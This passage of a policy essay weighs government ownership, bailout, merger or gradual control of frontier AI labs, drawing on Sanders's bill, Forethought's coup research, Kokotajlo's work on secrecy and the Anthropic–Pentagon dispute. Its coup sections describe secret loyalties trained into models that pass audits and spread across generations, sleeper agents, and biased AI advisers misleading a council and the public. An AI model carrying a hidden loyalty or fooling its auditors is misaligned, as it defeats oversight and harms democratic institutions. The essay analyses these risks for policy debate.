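Intel is an imperfect precedent. Trump said the government would help the company in return for 10 per cent of it, but the leading labs have had plenty of investors willing to help. The American Action Forum notes that stakes in the labs would be the first the federal government has taken in an industry's most dominant firms. The government does have other things to offer them. Wessner and Tutino's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes a deal with the nuclear company Westinghouse in which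 the administration promised help with financing, land and permits, all of which data centre developers also need.

OpenAI's offer would also give the public little. Traders Union's *U.S. weighs options to take AI stakes as sector profits surge* reports that OpenAI hoped for a $1 trillion valuation, which would make a 5 per cent gift worth $50 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, as Sanders proposes for his own fund, each American would get about $7 a year. Even if every company covered by his bill gave 5 per cent, the payment would be around $100.

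A government stake in an AI company might benefit the company more than the government. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and pointed out that the government would then profit from the company's growth. That could make officials reluctant to delay a profitable model or fine its maker.

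### Whether the public needs the votes

Many people who want the public to share in AI profits see no reason for it to control the companies. The government could tax profits or hold non-voting shares, as some law professors have suggested, according to Traders Union. Voting shares would bring political interference, and the public can share in profits without them. The American Action Forum expects that suppliers would compete for the White House's favour instead of making better products, and that private directors would be afraid to vote against the government's representatives.

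Sanders replies that a dividend does nothing to prevent harm. In an interview carried by Newsday, he said the public needed "a significant seat at the table" to protect ordinary people from it. A $1,000 payment is little comfort to someone who has lost a career to AI. The worst outcomes, such as a model escaping human control, may leave nobody to compensate.

An argument from DeHaven, who opposes government stakes of any kind, supports his reply. DeHaven argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Making the stake non-voting would not fix this, because the temptation to go easy on a company comes from the money, and the government would still have half of that. A non-voting stake could give the government a reason to want fast growth while leaving it without a vote to slow that growth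 down.

Still, the reply shows only that somebody outside the companies should be able to stop them. Sanders also needs to show why this requires public ownership, since a regulator with no shares could do it. The government has already had Anthropic restrict access to a model without owning any of the company. The best argument for a board seat is that a director can spot problems early by asking for test results before a release, while a regulator may depend on what the company chooses to report. The public learned of the OpenAI staff's warnings from a newspaper.

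The bill also makes the control Sanders promises hard to deliver. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", but the text bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. If its directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business all voted to delay their next models, that would look a lot like coordination. If only one company delayed, the others could overtake it.

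The American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that directors with the same five goals would vote alike across the industry whatever the bill says. It also points out that American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Both problems come from putting one shareholder in every company. The current text has no exception for safety, and Congress could resolve both problems by adding one that lets the commission order a joint pause but not, for example, fix prices.

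The payments would also create a political difficulty, because a commission that held back a lucrative model would be cutting the income of people who had come to rely on them. Dividends can swing widely even without such decisions. By the bill's own figures, Alaska's fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

### Taking over a lab that fails

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan E. Sanders want the government to go further and run the labs, but only if the labs fail. In their Schneier on Security essay, which The Guardian published in August 2026, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The leading models are similar, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

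If investors gave up on the companies, the two authors would turn the companies' research teams into public laboratories and run their data centres like utilities. Shareholders and executives would get no golden parachute. The government would publish more about how the models work, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and decide whether a large training run was worth its cost to the public. It would also drop the pursuit of AGI, which the authors consider fanciful and antisocial. Aschenbrenner's project, by contrast, would put the state in charge of the same labs in order to build AGI first.

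AI shares fell in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent on 5 November, The Next Web reported, and Reuters listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. That made a bailout easier to imagine, because the labs have promised to spend money they have yet to raise. If a lab could not find new investors, it would have to cut its computing or default on its suppliers, and the government would have to decide whether to step in.

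The government could rescue a lab with a loan, but shareholders might then keep the company and the profits if it recovered, while taxpayers carried much of the risk. Schneier and his co-author would have the government take ownership of the lab instead. Rescues can also lead to long periods of state control that nobody fully planned. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis, and Trump said on the June flight where he discussed AI stakes that he was still thinking about selling shares in them.

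Senator Sanders's bill would forbid using the wealth fund to prop up a failing AI company. Congress could still find the money elsewhere, and a government that owned half of every large AI company would have an extra reason to do so, because its fund would shrink if they collapsed. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if share prices fell. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but the payments it received would fall with share prices.

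The failure that the two authors had in mind did not happen in the autumn. Anthropic's listing went ahead in the middle of the slump, and investors have not rejected the company, though they may yet change their minds.

If one lab failed while others survived, the government might get less than it hoped for. Under the essay's proposal, researchers would receive civil service pay, and the essay acknowledges that those who object could leave for any private lab still able to pay more. Google would probably be one of those labs. The public lab would also need a lot of money to keep up. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year total $70.7 billion, about a third of the $200 billion that Congress oversees for all research and development, according to the essay.

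A government can run its own AI lab without taking over a private one. Schneier and his co-author point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which have public labs, and to Germany and Australia, whose national supercomputing centres let the public run AI models. These add to what private companies offer. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund, launched in 2026, instead invests in domestic start-ups. All of these efforts spend far less than a leading American lab, so they give other countries a public alternative but little power over OpenAI or Google.

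Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, thinks waiting for a crash would miss the point. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to hold. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit the company over the risk. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms acceptable.

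He argues more convincingly that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating the danger to attract investors. Public ownership would help officials find out, because they could read the test results and question the staff. But if the warnings were true, the government would own a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and would still have to decide whether to switch it off.

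## The case that government control would concentrate power in the state

If the government ran the leading labs, its officials would see the safety test results, hold the weights and decide who could use the most capable models. Aschenbrenner and Sanders want public officials to have at least some of that power, though for very different reasons. Their critics ask who could stop those officials if they misused it.

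Critics of government control fall into two groups. Researchers who expect AI to become far more capable fear that a few people inside a government project could take control of the country and keep it. Free-market writers fear that politicians could abuse the labs in more familiar ways, to reward friends, punish enemies and influence what people read.

### What disappears in a merger

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the researchers' fear in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published the paper a few weeks after the USCC called for a Manhattan Project-like programme. The paper compares a future with several Western AGI projects to a future with only one. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work closely with the labs either way, so their question is more about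 the number of projects than about who owns the labs. They think merging the projects would concentrate power in three ways.

Merging the labs into one project would end the competition between them. The project would have more chips and researchers than any lab has today, and few people outside it would be able to tell whether it was behaving well. Today, a Google engineer has the expertise to spot a strange claim in an OpenAI safety report, and Google has a commercial reason to point it out. After a merger, that engineer would work for the same project or would have no comparable model to test the claim against. The project would also face less pressure to prove that its models serve their users rather than their maker, because users would have no alternative.

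People outside the project would also get worse access to AI. Labs sell their best models quickly and fairly cheaply because a competitor will do it if they don't. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson think people would lose much more than a good chatbot, because future systems may be able to do the work of scientists, lawyers and political strategists. A newspaper investigating the government might have to use a much weaker model than the government's.

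Finally, the project would merge with the executive branch. A president has limited time and can involve himself more deeply in one project than in each of five. The project would gain government resources unrelated to AI, and the government and the project would become less independent of each other. Today, a president who wants something from a private lab has to persuade people he did not appoint and cannot dismiss.

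The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how well rivals check each other. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, reportedly warned about the safeguards on Fable 5. But the complaints about OpenAI's model testing came from its own staff, through a newspaper. Competition doesn't guarantee public access either, since Anthropic withheld Mythos while it had several strong competitors.

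A government could design a single project to preserve some of these benefits, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson object that such arrangements would be easy to reverse. A private lab that stops selling its models loses its income, whereas a government project could change its sales policy and carry on. They ask what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

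### How sure the researchers are

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate, though they call this very uncertain and describe their work as a rough research note. They say more firmly that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well a project is designed matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

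Their conclusion depends on there being other ways to get the benefits of a merger. They think regulation could stop American labs from cutting corners to beat each other, and that the government could help several labs protect their weights. They acknowledge that they are not security experts and that good regulation is hard, especially in such a new field. If either alternative failed, the case for a merger would be stronger.

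The danger from AI itself matters even more. Forethought's two researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger cut that risk by a fifth but added five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI started at 10 per cent, the merger would reduce it by only two points, less than the five it added to the risk of dictatorship. If it started at 50 per cent, the reduction would be ten points, which would outweigh the added risk.

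A high estimate of the danger doesn't settle the question, though, since Barnett and Scher hold one and still oppose a national project.

Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single project is certain, as some people claim when they argue for designing a good one early. They agree that starting early would make sense if it were. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of labs, they argue, but not necessarily to one. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $300 billion, two labs could split the sales and each make a $50 billion profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

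### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, examines the worst case. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The paper describes three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group seize power without other people's help.

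**A workforce loyal to one leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him, and he might do so without planning a coup. In one of the paper's examples, the armed forces hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The president insists that the robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president but don't make clear which comes first. So when he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

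Better instructions might be hard to write because laws, orders and moral rules often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. This problem doesn't arise with today's military AI systems because a human operator makes the legal judgements, but that operator would no longer be there.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that has been trained into a model. The model would behave normally and pass its tests until that person or group needed it. If AI had replaced most of a lab's staff, the chief executive could order the AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could do the same to its successor, and so on, until one of the models was running military equipment. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

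A few people might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. In one scenario, a government has centralised AI, and its president hacks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections, spy on the public and prosecute selected opponents. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers.

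### Five million workers or fifty billion

In one paper's estimate, shown in a diagram, a single project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI system by 2030. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, roughly five times the average American's 1,800 or so. The copies would therefore be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers.

The calculation assumes that AI can match human experts, that companies can still afford many more chips by 2030, and that each copy needs about as much computation as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so a footnote in the paper gives a much wider range for the workforce, from 5 million to 50 billion.

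Both ends of that wider range imply a total of about 10^23 operations a second. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15, so the workforce would need around 100 million H100s, even if they ran at full speed all the time. That is about 57 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 16 times the combined fleets of the five leading labs, so a merged project would reach it sooner than any single lab. The power drawn by OpenAI's fleet rose more than ninefold in two years, and if growth continues at anything like that rate, the total is conceivable for 2030.

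Forethought also claims that such a workforce could put far more labour into military research than the whole world does today. This is doubtful at the bottom of the range, because 5 million workers is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide. But 5 million might be enough for someone planning a coup, since that many obedient workers would still outnumber the civilian staff of the US federal government.

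In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson discussed an estimate of about 10 per cent for the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it doesn't measure how much a single project would add to the danger.

### Why one project would be harder to check

Merging the labs might make little difference to whether a president could get an obedient AI workforce, because even with five separate labs he would need only one willing to build it. The number of projects matters much more for secret loyalties and exclusive access.

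An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in an AI model needs to understand how one could be hidden. If several labs have similar abilities, one lab's experts can examine another's model. A single project with a large lead would know far more about these methods of hiding than anyone outside it, so in practice it would have to audit itself. It would probably use its own AI, which might have the same secret loyalty.

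Having several suppliers could also provide protection after the models were in use. The army could use one lab's model to monitor another's, so a model with a hidden loyalty would have to avoid detection by one that did not share it. With one supplier, every system the government used could have the same hidden loyalty or security flaw.

Exclusive access would be easier to arrange because only one organisation would have frontier models, and no competitor would force it to share them. A senior official could limit the best model to a dozen people on security grounds. Even if the restriction were justified, those people would have abilities that Congress, the courts and the press did not have.

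Forethought's coup paper recommends against a single AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. It also favours partnerships with private companies over nationalisation.

### From an emergency merger to an unchecked council

A scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses invented companies and events to show how this could happen without a dramatic seizure of power.

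In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The system improves itself quickly, and competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it places all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives, and calls the arrangement Project Fortress. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

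By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI, infrastructure and income redistribution. Only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the best systems.

The president then proposes to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would give the merged company 60 per cent of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the deal would cause an economic collapse and let China pull ahead, and the proposal goes no further. The models run on Apex technology and are subtly biased towards Apex, but the weaker models available to everyone else can't detect the bias. When members of the public ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers tell them it is in the national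 interest.

By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size. Executives at Apex and Paradox control the systems that write most of the council's proposals, assess the options and decide what the other members see. They could seize power openly but do not need to.

The important loss under the council is independent information, because six of its nine members have no reliable way to learn that Apex's three members are misleading them. Formally, the council does not look like a dictatorship, since Apex holds only a third of the seats and the president remains in office.

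In the story, company executives who gained seats on a government body defeat the elected president and end up in control. It is therefore better evidence against merging the labs with the state than against the state as such. The story also requires that no foreign government, university or disgruntled employee exposes the bias in the models, and that the economy grows by about 20 per cent a year for six years.

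The article is not independent support for Forethought's position either, because Hadshar wrote it, as an 80,000 Hours interview with her shows, and researchers who make this argument often comment on each other's drafts.

Putting good people in charge may not be enough to prevent the scenario. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, an essay he describes as deliberately one-sided, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a successful single project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts whoever holds it. He argues that people behave well partly because others reward them for it, punish them when they don't, and tell them when they are wrong. Someone with enough power no longer needs the rewards or fears the punishments, and may stop hearing criticism. People willing to act badly to get power are also more likely to get it.

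Cotton-Barratt also objects that everyone else would live at the project's mercy. He thinks this is wrong in itself, even under a kind ruler, much as slavery is wrong even when the master is benevolent. The 80,000 Hours article discusses the opposite view, that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents and could afford to make everyone rich. It describes this view as plausible but unconvincing. Even if that view were right, people would have no recourse if the rulers changed their minds.

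### What secrecy would add

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to the secrecy in many plans for a government project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicts that whoever first builds AGI will try to hide it for months, fearing a public backlash, a government shutdown and faster competition. He expects them to use the system to build more powerful ones during that time.

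Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would also decide what the AI could do for the military, whether it should obey the company or the government when the two disagreed, and whether to delay it for repairs. Bringing in outside experts would help, but any of them could leak the secret.

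He thinks even an executive with bad intentions would want the president involved. If an employee exposed a project the president knew nothing about, the president might shut it down. If the company had already told him that the technology was vital and that China must not get it, he would be more likely to call the employee a traitor. The White House could then help discredit the whistleblower, and no other part of the government could easily stop the project.

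The Manhattan Project's leaders hid the project from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies found out. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. He expects China to learn about a secret AGI project too, in which case the secrecy would mostly affect Americans.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would cause a reckless race and that the best plan was for good people to build AGI first. He now believes the race is happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power. He wants the labs to publish what their most capable systems can do, along with the argument that those systems are safe. He also wants the labs to let outside scientists study the systems, while still guarding the weights against terrorists.

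The argument also applies to private companies, which Kokotajlo expects to keep the same secrets. So far they have been more open than he feared. Anthropic announced Mythos even though the public could not use it, and OpenAI said publicly that it was holding back its newest model. But a government project justified mainly as protection from spies would have a ready reason to disclose less. Congress would learn that the project existed through the Senate confirmations that Aschenbrenner suggests, but those confirmations would not give outside scientists a way to test the model.

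### Favouritism and "Central Government AI"

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes nationalisation for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. He argues that once officials own part of an industry, they have to decide which companies deserve support and which uses of the technology are acceptable, and companies then put their effort into pleasing politicians.

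His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set routes and prices for American airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter asked Kahn to help fix the board. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence over it was so entrenched that only abolishing it would work. An agency that owned half of OpenAI might have a similar reason to protect the company from new competitors.

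Thierer also cites the Trump administration's special share in U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government able to keep a steel plant open could use the same kind of influence to shape an AI model's answers.

Thierer thinks officials would be tempted to use control of AI to influence what the public reads and hears. He accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night comedians' remarks about Trump. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warns in the same article that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself". If one state-controlled model answered most of the public's questions, officials would have less need to threaten individual news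 outlets.

The objection has support inside Trump's circle. David Sacks, whom the R Street Institute article calls the president's AI czar, says nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already under way. He warns conservatives about "Central Government AI", which he thinks would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". The administration he was advising had taken stakes in about a dozen companies over the previous year.

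Some of Thierer's evidence counts against his conclusion. The government does not own the broadcasters that Carr threatened, so officials can put pressure on the media without nationalising anything. Ownership might make this easier, but the broadcasting example doesn't show by how much. Thierer also contrasts state control with a market of thousands of entrepreneurs, but that description fits the companies that build AI products better than it fits the few that train frontier models.

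### How much of this needs better AI

The dangers that the critics describe need very different levels of technology. The table gives a rough assessment as of December 2026.

| Step | AI required | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the labs in an emergency | None | An order that the companies and courts accept |
| Press a lab to change what its models tell people | None | A threat that the lab believes |
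| Reserve the best model for a few officials | Available now | Control over releases |
| Search private messages and prosecute opponents selectively | Available now for much of the searching | Access to the messages, and cooperative officials, prosecutors and judges |
| Replace most officials with obedient AI | More dependable than today's | A leader who can override objections |
| Pass a secret loyalty through several generations of models | AI that does nearly all AI research and can fool auditors | Few capable experts outside the project |
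| Replace the army, or build a new one in secret | Far beyond today's, with large numbers of capable robots | Factories and materials |

According to an April 2025 Forethought paper, all three routes to a coup depended on AI much more advanced than anything that existed then. Some of that gap has since closed. A small group with sole access to a model like Mythos would have a real advantage in hacking, but it would still be far from able to take over an army.

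An obedient bureaucracy could do a lot of damage much sooner. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. A president could already use AI to search the tax returns, permits and immigration records of his opponents and their donors for violations that officials would normally ignore. He would need far fewer people to find the violations, though he would still need people to bring the cases and judges to hear them. In many countries, elected leaders have removed the checks on their power step by step without AI, a process political scientists call backsliding.

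AI revenue could weaken another check on the state, its dependence on taxpayers. Governments that live on oil money tend to be less accountable than those that rely on taxes, and Forethought researchers think AI money could have the same effect. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, although it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. The risk would be greater if most people had also lost their jobs and could no longer pressure the government by striking.

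Supporters of a single project can't easily dismiss the more futuristic dangers as science fiction, because Aschenbrenner's project is meant to build superintelligence by about 2030. If it succeeded, it would probably provide the AI needed for every row of the table. If it failed, the country would be left with the more ordinary abuses, which a later government would have a better chance of reversing.

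### Courts, elections and companies

The best reply to the critics is that courts and elections restrain governments in ways they don't restrain companies. Voters elect a president and can remove one, but they have no such power over Anthropic's founders. Congress can refuse to fund a project, and a judge can block an unlawful order. The constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches generally restrict the government and not private firms, so a state-owned lab could face limits that OpenAI does not.

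Keeping the labs private also leaves power concentrated. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. He prefers a well-funded research commons, which would add a competitor without changing who owns the existing companies.

Some of the critics' own analysis supports the reply. Researchers at Forethought expect executives to face few obstacles to replacing their staff with AI, whereas a military that tried it would come under much closer scrutiny. They also think the leaders of AI projects are more likely to create secret loyalties than government officials or foreign spies are. A merger would remove the rivals who might catch those leaders, but the leaders would still be tempted to create secret loyalties if the labs stayed private.

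The critics can answer that courts do restrain companies, because the state enforces their rulings. The government can send marshals to arrest a chief executive who defies a judge, but those marshals work for the president, which makes it harder to enforce a ruling against him. Judges have always relied on officials being willing to obey the law over their superiors, and an AI workforce could remove that check.

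Elections may also come too late. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, Americans would vote in at most one presidential election, in November 2028, between the start of the project and its success. If the project were secret, voters would not know that it was at stake in that election.

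## The case that control will come without ownership

Some researchers expect officials to gain control of AI labs one step at a time, and to seize a company only if everything else has failed. They doubt there will be a day when the state takes over the labs, which is what both supporters and critics of a government project tend to picture.

### Thirteen sets of levers

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described this path in *Soft Nationalization*, published in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays. They thought his picture of a new Manhattan Project covered only a small part of what the government might do. They wanted people who work on AI safety to plan for the kind of government involvement that was likely, but they didn't recommend any of it.

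Their argument starts from Washington's aim of keeping its military and technological lead. As AI comes to matter more for that lead, officials will want control over the parts that affect it, such as hacking, weapons and China's access to the technology. Owning the labs would be a very expensive way to get that control. Private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry, which employed tens of thousands of people. Google and Meta build their products around their own models, so a government that wanted only the lab would have to separate it from the rest of the company. Officials who believe that competition put the United States ahead would also worry about losing the lead by ending that competition.

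Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight of a lab could start with reports, move on to early access to its models, and end with officials stationed there permanently, like the inspectors at American nuclear plants. A lab might first have to name its largest customers, then check every customer's identity, then turn away whole categories of foreigners. In the most severe version, a government agency would be the only distributor. Financial control could begin with a minority stake or a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, and end with a full buyout.

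They also wrote three scenarios. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure hundreds of researchers away in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and Washington restricts where key researchers can travel and work. In another, set in 2029, the discovery of Chinese drone swarms that fight without human control leads the government to put its own people on the labs' boards. In the harshest, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI turns out to make bioweapons easy to design. The government buys the company at its current valuation, takes over its staff and bans similar private research.

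That last scenario is a weak test of the theory because a small start-up with one dangerous technique is much easier to buy than OpenAI, let alone Google's AI business. Most of the obstacles that make Cheng and Katzke doubt a full takeover don't arise in it.

The term is also rather loose. If a reporting rule or a government contract counts as soft nationalisation, then the United States softly nationalised its banks and airlines long ago. Cheng and Katzke accept that the milder measures don't count as soft nationalisation on their own. A better test is whether the state has gained a say in who holds the weights, how the compute is divided, when a model is released or what people may do with it.

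### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review expects government control to grow roughly in stages. The government would begin with mandatory reports, model evaluations, and disclosure of large computing clusters and of incidents. Officials would then get a say in large training runs, risky releases and who can use the most dangerous capabilities. Next, labs would develop some models in classified settings, defence and intelligence agencies would come to depend on them, and the government would direct part of the labs' computing capacity. Seizure would become a serious option only if all of these measures fell short, or after a crisis.

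The essay lists four triggers that could push Washington into operational integration or beyond it:

- **A dangerous capability.** A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own maker admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release, or they can't evaluate it independently.
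- **Military dependence.** The armed forces come to rely on frontier models for targeting, logistics, cyber operations or early warning, and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the maker.
- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, someone finds a large loophole in the controls on overseas compute, or a rival pairs frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

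According to the essay, the likely result would resemble the defence industry. The labs would stay private but work under security clearances and reporting rules, and the government would have priority access to their services in an emergency. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents, antitrust and the constitution that nobody could answer quickly. In the essay's view, China already steers its labs closely without owning them.

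Four episodes since 2023 make it possible to check this forecast.

### A reporting rule that one signature ended

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models give the government information, including safety test results, and to make companies disclose large computing clusters. The Commerce Department then began writing detailed reporting rules.

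The state took over none of the four decisions. The labs still chose what to train and when to release it, and officials gained only the right to know about it. The Cairo Review nevertheless considers the order important because it established that frontier models are not purely a private matter.

That principle did not last long. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, in January 2025. A company could have challenged the rule in court, and Congress could have passed a law to overturn it or make it permanent, but a new president ended it without either, less than fifteen months after his predecessor signed the order.

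### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when it fell out with the Pentagon. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. Military and intelligence staff used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic's contracts ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

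In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording, and Amodei refused on 26 February.

The two sides partly agreed about the uses themselves. DW quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical for national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to control them and had offered to help improve them.

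They could not agree on who had the final word. Parnell said the Pentagon would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Amodei answered that the law offered too little protection. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule that out.

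According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. But both could be true, because an army that depends on a product might consider it dangerous if the supplier could withdraw it.

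Hegseth went ahead with the supply chain risk label but did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so he never had to test the disputed question of whether the Act could force a company to retrain its model. He formally applied the label to Claude on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he used two separate laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. President Trump banned the company across the whole government.

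Anthropic sued, and the courts split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label under one of the laws. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. That label rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They rejected the claim of retaliation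 because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deceit, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced limits that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does,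 the Pentagon's exclusion stands, and the appeals in both cases could last for years.

The dispute was over who decides a model's permitted uses. Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Any other lab that wants to work for the Pentagon now has to give up the final say over permitted uses. Hegseth could demand this as a buyer, backed by a security law that turned the end of a contract into a public accusation.

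Anthropic could contest the decision in court, where judges made the Pentagon explain it. The company could also afford to do so, since investors still valued it at $1.5 trillion in November, even though it told the courts that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller lab that depended mainly on government contracts might have signed.

### Thirty days, by agreement

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI rules. According to Mondaq, it changed its mind because of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

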